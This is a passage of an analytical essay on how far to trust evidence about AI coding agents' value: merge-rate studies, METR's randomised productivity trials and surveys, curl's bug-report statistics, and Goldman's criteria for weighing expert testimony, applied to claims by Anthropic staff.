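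Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a more favorable result. They compared how often 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones in Python projects introduced a bug. The agents' changes were about as likely to do so as the human ones, or less likely, and most of the differences were small enough to be chance. Because they measured introduced bugs rather than follow-up repairs, both studies could be right. The interval in the first study also extends down to 1.10, so it seems safest to say that agents' merged changes needed repair slightly more often, and that the great majority of changes from either source needed no detectable repair in their first month.

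### Why a merge rate is not a capability rate

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 fixes by six agents that were meant to make software run faster or use fewer resources. The strongest predictor of a merge was how often the project had merged agents' earlier pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them merged 33% of these fixes, compared with 57% for projects that had merged between 40% and 90%, and 84% for those that had merged more than 90%.

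The kind of inefficiency and the presence of tests made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged. Merged fixes did tend to replace existing lines, whereas rejected ones tended to add new mechanisms.

A project's past merge rate reflects its policy, but also how simple its code is and how well its people direct agents. Many of the merges also involved no second opinion, since the person who ran Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually merged the result too. Of 306 such merges, 209 happened within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges have no written comment from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a Codex fix meant to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. The patch checks a field that it never fills in, so the library still repeats the calculation whenever it draws decoded audio.

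The researchers then ran 30 merged fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Fixes that were practical to rebuild and measure were overrepresented in the sample, so 18 in 30 is not an estimate for all merged fixes. Ordinary bug fixes probably do better, because it is easier to see that a crash has stopped than to measure a speedup.

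Within a project, however, a merge is some evidence of quality. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same project and agent, with one fix merged and one refused. Without being told which was which, the model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. Merge rates from different projects are much harder to compare.

Suppose two projects each receive 100 agent-written fixes, of which 70 are correct. The first project's developer merges every fix that passes the tests, including all 70 correct fixes and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, for a merge rate of 90%. The second project requires a person to explain every AI-written change. It closes 50 fixes unread because nobody has explained them, and 35 of those are correct. Its maintainers review the other 50 carefully and merge 30 of the 35 correct fixes and one of the 15 wrong ones, for a merge rate of 31%.

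The agents' success rate is 70% in both projects, and neither merge rate is close to that. The project with the lower merge rate ends up with better code, since 97% of the fixes it merges are correct, compared with 78% in the other.

If one of two equally good agents sent 80% of its fixes to projects like the first and 20% to projects like the second, and the other did the reverse, their merge rates would be 78% and 43%. The actual merge rates for fixes by Codex and Copilot are 82% and 42%, so a gap nearly that large could arise without any difference in ability.

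Qi and colleagues' figures for performance fixes allow a partial check, because they compare the two agents in projects with similar records.

| Share of its other agent pull requests that the project merged | Copilot's performance fixes merged | Codex's performance fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 37% | 32% |
| 40–67% | 32% | 53% |
| 67–79% | 69% | 63% |
| 79–91% | 64% | 68% |
| Over 91% | 79% | 96% |
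| All projects | 50% | 73% |

Codex leads Copilot by 23 points overall. Across five groups of similar projects, Codex is far ahead in two, slightly ahead in one, and slightly behind in two. Differences in the projects the agents work on therefore seem to explain part of the gap but not all of it.

The rest of the difference between Copilot and Codex may not reflect ability either. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that when a maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, Copilot opens the pull request itself, so its failures are public. Copilot's work also needs someone else to merge it, while Codex users can often merge their own.

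Merged patches are not always the agent's work alone. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied merged pull requests from the four agents whose commits carry a mark. They found that 54% consisted entirely of commits marked as agent-written, while the rest included commits by a person or an unmarked agent.

If Albert had reported that the library merged his colleague's fix, readers would have learned that it satisfied somebody. How much that meant would have depended on who merged it and how closely that person had checked it. METR's maintainer reviews come closer to measuring code quality.

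### How far the findings apply to late 2026

AIDev names the agent behind each pull request but not the model. Its main subset ends on 1 August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was still fairly new and before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the model Shambaugh used on matplotlib. Research published in 2026 can still describe older models. The follow-up study, for example, came out in September 2026, but the merges it examined end in July 2025. Qi and colleagues' data run to October 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' to November.

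The share of fixes that fail because of bad code is probably lower now, and the figure of 1.62 may no longer hold. Problems caused by people should last longer, since better models don't stop two contributors from fixing the same bug, give volunteers more time or make owners review their own merges. Duplicate fixes and unanswered pull requests may even have become more common, since AI World found that agents' share of pull requests has risen.

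More recent data on pull requests are scarce. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) used review comments from December 2024 to the end of September 2026 to measure how often reviewers point contributors to existing code that their change doesn't touch, such as a function they could have reused. Reviewers did this in 6.5% of their comments on agents' work, with no robust difference between agents and people. An agent that knew little about the wider project should need more such reminders. But the sample mixes old and new models, and many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who already knew the code.

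### Maintainers' workload

Agents have made it easy to write a patch or a bug report, but somebody still has to check each one. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, argue that this adds to the load on maintainers, many of whom have little funding. The six accept that submissions may improve, but point out that people will still have to review the extra ones.

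The newest large study, *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers bug reports rather than patches, with 120,918 reports to 101 projects from January 2024 to September 2026. The share that visibly involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that received a verdict, the share maintainers confirmed as real bugs rose by about five percentage points per quarter. However, the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% to 52%, so some of the reviewing may only have been postponed.

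The effect on maintainers depended on who had found the bug. When a person found it and used AI to investigate or describe it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions per report than the average of about two on comparable reports without visible AI involvement. Some of the extra actions were useful investigation, and others were requests for more information. When AI had found the bug, maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions, but fewer than one in five of those reports received any reply, so the drop hardly shows that AI saved maintainers work.

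Several maintainers have become more positive about the reports they receive. The data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026, after the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April the share was back to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the reports as "high volume, high quality". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, has also seen a change from poor AI submissions to "real reports". However, a real bug takes longer to deal with than a false one that a maintainer can dismiss.

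Maintainers increasingly use AI themselves. Liu and colleagues found that the share of maintainers' replies that visibly involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, mostly for examining code and suggesting fixes. But AI help doesn't always reduce maintainers' work. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), maintainers who adopted GitHub's AI reviewer went on to review about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. The project may get more done as a result, but the maintainer also has more work.

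The clearest gains come from maintainers such as Balter and de Icaza, who run agents on their own projects. They choose the task, know the code and can stop when the results are poor. A maintainer who receives a stranger's AI-written patch has none of these advantages unless the stranger has checked it first. Liu and colleagues reran every test case and had colleagues look for mistakes before submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found. Maintainers confirmed 37 of them and rejected two.

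## How well engineers judge the help they get from AI

An engineer who has just fixed a bug with a model's help can report what the model produced, how much time it saved, and what it can do in general. Albert makes all three kinds of claim in his thread: the bug fix, the hours Anthropic's staff saved, and the changed timelines.

Engineers can directly observe only what the model produced, such as a patch and whether the program still crashes with it. They have to estimate how much time the model saved, because they usually do each job only once and don't see how long it would have taken without the model. For example, the time Shambaugh saved on issue #209 depends on his guess that it would have taken him perhaps another week by hand. A single engineer can observe even less of what a model can do in general, since the engineer never tries it on most tasks.

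A randomised trial can compare work done with and without AI, at least for a group of engineers. If chance decides which jobs they do with AI, the two sets of jobs should be about equally hard, so any large difference in time is probably due to the AI.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

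Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on. One came from stdlib, a JavaScript library whose function for splitting text into sentences counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use generative AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, sent the finished change through the project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes the reviewer asked for.

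METR set the list of tasks before the coin toss to avoid a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing the same function in more lines.

The developers finished 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. After adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each issue to be, METR found that issues took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2% to 39% longer.

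The table shows what each estimate would mean for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

At the end of the trial, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. That estimate was 39 percentage points from the measured result and well outside the confidence interval. Their average estimate had changed by only four points after months of work.

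The developers had a fair idea of which issues would take long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. METR's measurement also relied on the developers' own reports of how long each task took. They reported those times well enough, but they misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, with or without AI.

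The screen recordings suggest why the developers felt faster. METR labelled what developers were doing about every ten seconds in 74 usable recordings. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They were also idle a little more. Some said that working with AI took less effort. An hour of supervising an agent may feel shorter than an hour of typing, though METR did not test this. The developers also produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so anyone who judged progress by the amount of code would have thought the work was going well.

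### Possible causes and objections

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it on tasks they would have finished sooner by hand. They knew the code very well, which left less for a model to contribute. The projects were large and complicated. The models lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers had picked up over the years. Finally, the models' output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up the models' code.

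The evidence was mixed or missing for ten other possible causes, and pointed against the remaining six. METR warns against putting much weight on any one of these findings, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. The causes of the slowdown are therefore less certain than the slowdown itself.

METR's study had only sixteen developers, but it randomised tasks rather than people, so a slow developer added slow tasks to both sides of the comparison. Other ways of measuring time and analysing the data gave similar results. However, the confidence interval for the slowdown comes within two percentage points of zero, so a modest bias that METR missed could have made no effect look like a slowdown. A much larger bias would be needed to hide the 20% speedup that the developers thought they got. The evidence that they overestimated AI's help is therefore stronger than the evidence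 that AI slowed them down.

Critics also pointed to the developers' lack of practice with Cursor. Nearly all of them had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR gave them only basic training. METR replies that developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and that it saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But 50 hours is not much more than a working week, and Balter's experience suggests that learning to work with an agent can take longer. METR lists poor use of the tools among the possible causes it could neither confirm nor rule out.

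METR accepts the objection that the developers knew the code unusually well. Developers slowed down more on the issues they knew best, and METR says its results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The result therefore applies to experts working on their own mature projects with the tools of early 2025.

A later test shows how a model can produce useful code without saving its user time. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt issues of the same kind by itself. Its changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR then reviewed some of the changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge. The agent often got the core of the task right but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. Such a patch would have solved part of the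 problem, but a developer might still have needed longer to understand and finish it than to write their own.

### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many open-source developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, allowing AI now cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

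Taken at face value, these results suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both intervals include no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. This seems to be a misreading, because the estimate is about the same size but has changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

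METR treats the results with caution because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some developers refused to take part. Among those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

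If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can greatly understate how much time it saves them. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 50 minutes on each of the other four, for a total of 230 minutes out of 1,000, or 23%. If the developer submits only the first six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 5%.

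Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

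METR therefore thinks its figures are likely to understate the true speedup, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's conclusion seems right, though the refusals are poor evidence of a large gain. The developers refused because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, and the first trial had shown how wrong that expectation could be. They may also have disliked working without AI because it was more tiring. But even if they overestimated how much time AI would save, the trial would still understate the saving if the tasks they held back were even somewhat more suited to AI than the ones they submitted.

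### Later surveys and a fixed task

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower median answers, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

AI can increase an engineer's speed more than the value of their work, because people take on different work when some of it takes less time. Suppose an engineer spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work at the usual pace, and the other 10 on charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report being three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much to the team as 20 hours of ordinary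 work, the week's output is worth 50 hours of ordinary work, a gain of 25%.

Even the lower answers may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have been correcting a real bias or overcorrecting for it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also lean towards people with strong views on AI.

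In the same survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, during the first trial, in which METR measured a slowdown. The respondents were not the trial's developers and did different work, so the slowdown doesn't show that their estimates were wrong, but the trial's developers would probably have given similar ones.

Transcripts of people's work with an agent can reduce the guesswork in judging how much it helped, but not eliminate it. In a small exercise in January 2026, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven employees' Claude Code sessions to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. The researcher treated them as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because the transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent.

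A newer design avoids the problem of developers who won't work without AI by giving it to everyone. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold one back, and METR could score the result by timing the script instead of asking people how they felt. The pilot compares two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how either would compare with no AI. It does show that at least some of the progress in models reaches the people who use them.

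Measurements of whole teams are harder to interpret. *Vibe Coding* cites data the company Faros collected from the software tools of 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer who finishes a change in half the time may honestly report saving time, even if a colleague then spends longer reviewing it.

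METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at Anthropic as a whole and how fast its models were improving. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that the models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the difference. That would be hard to reconcile with AI still slowing engineers down. But the assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

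At the end of 2026, AI very probably saves experienced developers time, and the slowdown of early 2025 no longer describes current tools. The size of the saving is much less certain. No later trial has shown that developers have become better at estimating it, so a claim of a threefold speedup still deserves a good deal of doubt.

### Logged outcomes at OpenAI

A company can also check the outcomes of tasks its staff gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, does this for the company's own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

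| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who mostly had agents monitor training runs would get a much better impression of them than a colleague who had them write serving code, and both could be describing their experience accurately.

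These figures include the failures, but they also depend on judgement. In an earlier report with the same main title, from September, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or failure and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated its method for the November comparison. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed, so they rely on the same kind of guess as an engineer's claim to have saved time. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks the model was bound to fail, the success rate would have risen even with the same model.

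The November report also includes a survey of OpenAI staff. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent, out of 101, would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". Staff could value an agent this highly even though it fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, because it can still save a lot of time if handing over a task and checking the result are quick.

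If an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks that take a researcher three hours, and its failed attempts are useless, the researcher still has to do 54% of the tasks by hand. That averages 0.54 × 180, or about 97 minutes per task, plus the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. If instructions and checking take 30 minutes, the total is about 127 minutes, which saves 53. If they take 100 minutes, the total is about 197, and the researcher loses 17 minutes by using the agent. The agent saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes.

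Real cases are more complicated than this example, because a failed attempt can still be a useful start and researchers can steer an agent that has gone wrong. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Still, the example shows why we can't tell how much time people save from a log of completed tasks unless it also records the time they spent on instructions, supervision, checking and repair.

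### The trial and the June 2024 report

METR's first trial bears most directly on Albert's remark that Claude was saving his colleagues hours. It used models closely related to the one he was praising, and its developers were experienced, as many of Anthropic's engineers are. Those developers believed AI had sped them up by 20% when they had worked 19% more slowly. Engineers at Anthropic could have made the same mistake in 2024, so their impression alone is weak evidence that Claude was saving them time.

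METR's trial doesn't show that the people Albert described were losing time. Its developers were working on code they had known for years, while Albert's engineer was using somebody else's library and may never have read the code that contained the bug. That is closer to the kind of work where METR thought a large speedup was possible. Albert also said that people with no coding experience were saving hours, but the trial didn't include anyone like them. Someone who can't program would otherwise have had to ask a colleague or go without, so there may be no sensible baseline for measuring the hours saved.

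The trial gives no reason to doubt the bug fix itself. Its developers misjudged how AI affected the time their work took, but they used it to fix real bugs and sent their changes through demanding reviews.

Even if Albert had published a patch that removed the cause of the bug, it would not have shown that the model saved the engineer any time. The engineer might have spent an afternoon on prompts and failed attempts when fixing the bug by hand would have taken an hour. The patch would still have shown that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was capable of writing it.

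If the engineers came to expect powerful AI sooner because they felt much more productive, the trial undermines their reason, since that feeling can be wrong by 39 percentage points. But if they changed their minds after watching the model find the cause of a bug that they thought only a good engineer could find, the trial gives little reason to doubt what they observed.

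## When an engineer's report or changed timeline should change other people's minds

Readers of Albert's thread didn't see the bug, the patch or the conversation with the model. They have only what other people say they saw and concluded. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or foreign countries also comes from such testimony, so it would be unreasonable to ignore it here. But some witnesses deserve much more trust than others, and readers can often tell which ones without being experts.

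### What gives testimony weight

In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how people who know little about a field can decide which expert to believe. Some philosophers hold that a person's word alone gives a listener some reason to believe it. Goldman leaves that question open, because what the listener learns about the speaker can matter much more. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions, but not after seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

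A juror can similarly ask whether an eyewitness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five things to look at when judging experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, how other experts rate them, their interests, and their past record.

A reader weighing a report that a model fixed a bug can ask whether the witness saw the fix, is able to judge it, stands to gain from the story, has given details that others can check, and reached the conclusion independently of others who say the same.

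Having something to gain can distort a witness's opinion even when the witness is sincere. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias might not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Someone who reads a single favourable study can't tell whether the sponsor's interests affected its conclusion.

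Details help even readers who can't assess them. Someone who doesn't program can still see whether programmers found fault with a patch and whether its author had an answer. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection, while the other side leaves objections unanswered, probably knows more. He warns that a quick and polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

### Why agreement can add almost nothing

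How much a claim is strengthened by many people repeating it depends on how they came to believe it. Suppose an engineer would announce a fix 90% of the time if it was sound and 30% of the time if it only hid the symptom. The announcement is three times as likely if the fix is sound, so a reader who had put the chance of a sound fix at 50% should raise it to 75%.

Now suppose a newsletter that repeats 80% of such claims, without checking any of them, repeats the engineer's. The chance that both the engineer and the newsletter announce the fix is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% if the fix is sound and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% if it isn't. The ratio is still three to one, so the newsletter adds no evidence that the fix is sound, and nine more like it wouldn't add any either.

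Goldman calls a source like this newsletter a "non-discriminating reflector". He shows that if X already believes a claim H, Y's agreement is extra evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y must be less likely to agree with X when X is wrong than when X is right. Y can manage this by looking at the facts separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by starting from X's reasons, looking for flaws in them and agreeing only after finding none.

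If an equally reliable second engineer tested the patch independently, the ratio would rise from 3 to 9 and the reader's estimate from 75% to 90%. If a colleague only read the first engineer's reasoning, and would endorse 90% of sound fixes but 45% of bad ones, the ratio would rise to 6 and the estimate to about 86%. Goldman argues that, because independence matters, a small group of experts can outweigh a larger group that disagrees.

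### Albert's thread as testimony

Albert passed on what a colleague had said, and nothing in the thread shows that he watched the model fix the bug. The engineer did see the result, and could presumably tell whether the program worked again. Albert was well placed to report his colleagues' opinions. He said they were among the best engineers he knew, but he didn't name them, so nobody outside Anthropic can check that judgment.

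Albert also had an obvious interest in the success of a model his company was releasing that day. The engineer's interest was weaker, especially if this was a private remark to a colleague. But Albert chose which remark to publish, so his interest could affect what readers saw even if the engineer was sincere. The thread also leaves out the details other programmers would need to check the fix.

Some of the apparent agreement with Albert came from people repeating him. AI News and Mowshowitz reproduced or summarised the thread, and neither had another source for the bug. Maggie Vo gave separate evidence of the model's usefulness when she said it could do half her job, but she worked for the same company as Albert and wasn't describing the same event.

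TBPN Digest's *Alex Albert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 launch* (2025) reports Albert making a similar claim at a later launch, when he said engineers were texting him that the new model was exceptional. Both models scored well above their predecessors, so the praise may have been deserved each time. But if engineers send Albert praise whenever Anthropic releases a model, readers can't use it to judge whether a particular model is a large advance or a small one.

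The thread is therefore good evidence that someone at Anthropic was impressed. It is also fairly good evidence that the model fixed something, since such claims were ordinary by mid-2024. But it is weak evidence that the model did anything that should change a stranger's expectations.

### Daniel Stenberg and the curl bug reports

People who change their minds in public can be better witnesses than people who say what everyone expected. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads its development, spent much of 2025 complaining about AI-written security reports. In a July 2025 post, he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless model-generated text. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that curl would stop paying for reports at the end of January.

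By 3 April, Stenberg was describing a flood of ordinary security reports with less slop, many of them "really good" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Later that month, he declared the slop problem over in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). He published figures both before and after he changed his mind.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 15.4% | 19.4% |
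| 2025 | under 5% | not given |
| Spring 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% |

The 43% is an average for 2026 before the scanner's results.

Stenberg does well on most of the tests. He reads the reports himself and knows the code better than almost anyone. He had no stake in AI companies looking good, and admitting that the reports had improved meant revising a complaint he had made for a year. The statistics and many of the reports are public.

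His figures still need care, because curl had stopped paying for reports in the meantime. That alone could have raised the confirmed share, without any improvement in AI, by driving away people who submitted rubbish in the hope of a reward. But it doesn't explain why more real vulnerabilities were reported. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share that Stenberg's team confirmed had at least tripled, so confirmed vulnerabilities per week had risen about sixfold. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. More people may have been looking, but they were using AI to find real vulnerabilities.

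Stenberg also asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, and maintainers from more than two dozen said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. But these maintainers were much more independent of one another than the newsletters that repeated Albert, because each project receives and checks its own reports.

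His change of mind was smaller than it may look. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blogger's collection of links, quotes a Swedish news report from January saying that he already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that in a talk around the same time he blamed the people submitting slop more than the AI. So he had already accepted that AI could help find real bugs when the typical report was still terrible. The typical report then improved in the spring, which is better evidence of how often the tools succeed than a new list of successes would be.

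Stenberg didn't become an enthusiast either. Anthropic had presented its model Mythos as dangerously good at finding security flaws, but he pointed out in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) that it had found one in curl. The link-sharing site bubbles.town quotes his conclusion that the hype "was primarily marketing". An engineer who praises some AI results and criticises others gives readers more information than one who praises them all.

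*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) applies the same scrutiny to a free scanning service from Anthropic. In November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Some of the included patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves. In September, the scanner had also led to the discovery of what Stenberg called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

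Stories of converted sceptics also have a selection problem, because people are less likely to report on a sceptic who tries a new model and remains unimpressed. This is less of a problem in Stenberg's case because he had been publishing his project's figures for years, including the bad ones.

### The case for and against trusting insiders

Engineers at an AI company use its models before release, know which tasks the models fail at, and can watch a colleague try the same thing twenty times. They may know how many bugs a model failed to fix, when outsiders have heard only about one it fixed. If the engineers Albert described had spent weeks with the new model, their opinion could rest on far more evidence than the one case he mentioned.

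But insiders often can't publish that evidence, and they share an employer, much of their information and sometimes a financial interest. Goldman worries about biases that affect a whole research community, because a novice who asks a second expert from that community will meet the same bias. Engineers can also misjudge their own experience, as those in METR's trial did when they estimated how much time AI saved them.

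People with good access to information can still make careless public statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code, and later described this as "absolutely true" of his own company. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, concludes that this was probably false in any straightforward sense, and advises against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions.

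An insider's public statement can also sound more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. This matched the private version's central estimate of just under two, but omitted the uncertainty around it. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

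### An outside check on Anthropic

Outsiders can sometimes examine private evidence and report on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

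METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

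This is much better testimony than an employee's enthusiasm, because METR saw the data, knows how to interpret them and had less to gain. METR also looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's reasons instead of simply repeating the company's opinion, which is the second way Goldman says an extra witness can be useful. But it depended on Anthropic for access, data and people to interview, so the two aren't fully independent.

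Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious problem, because another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

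### Staff surveys in safety decisions

Anthropic has also used its employees' opinions to help decide whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. The model was near the limit of what most of its tests of autonomous ability could measure, so Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey.

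The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 45%, although the second group's opinion should worry the company far more.

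Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

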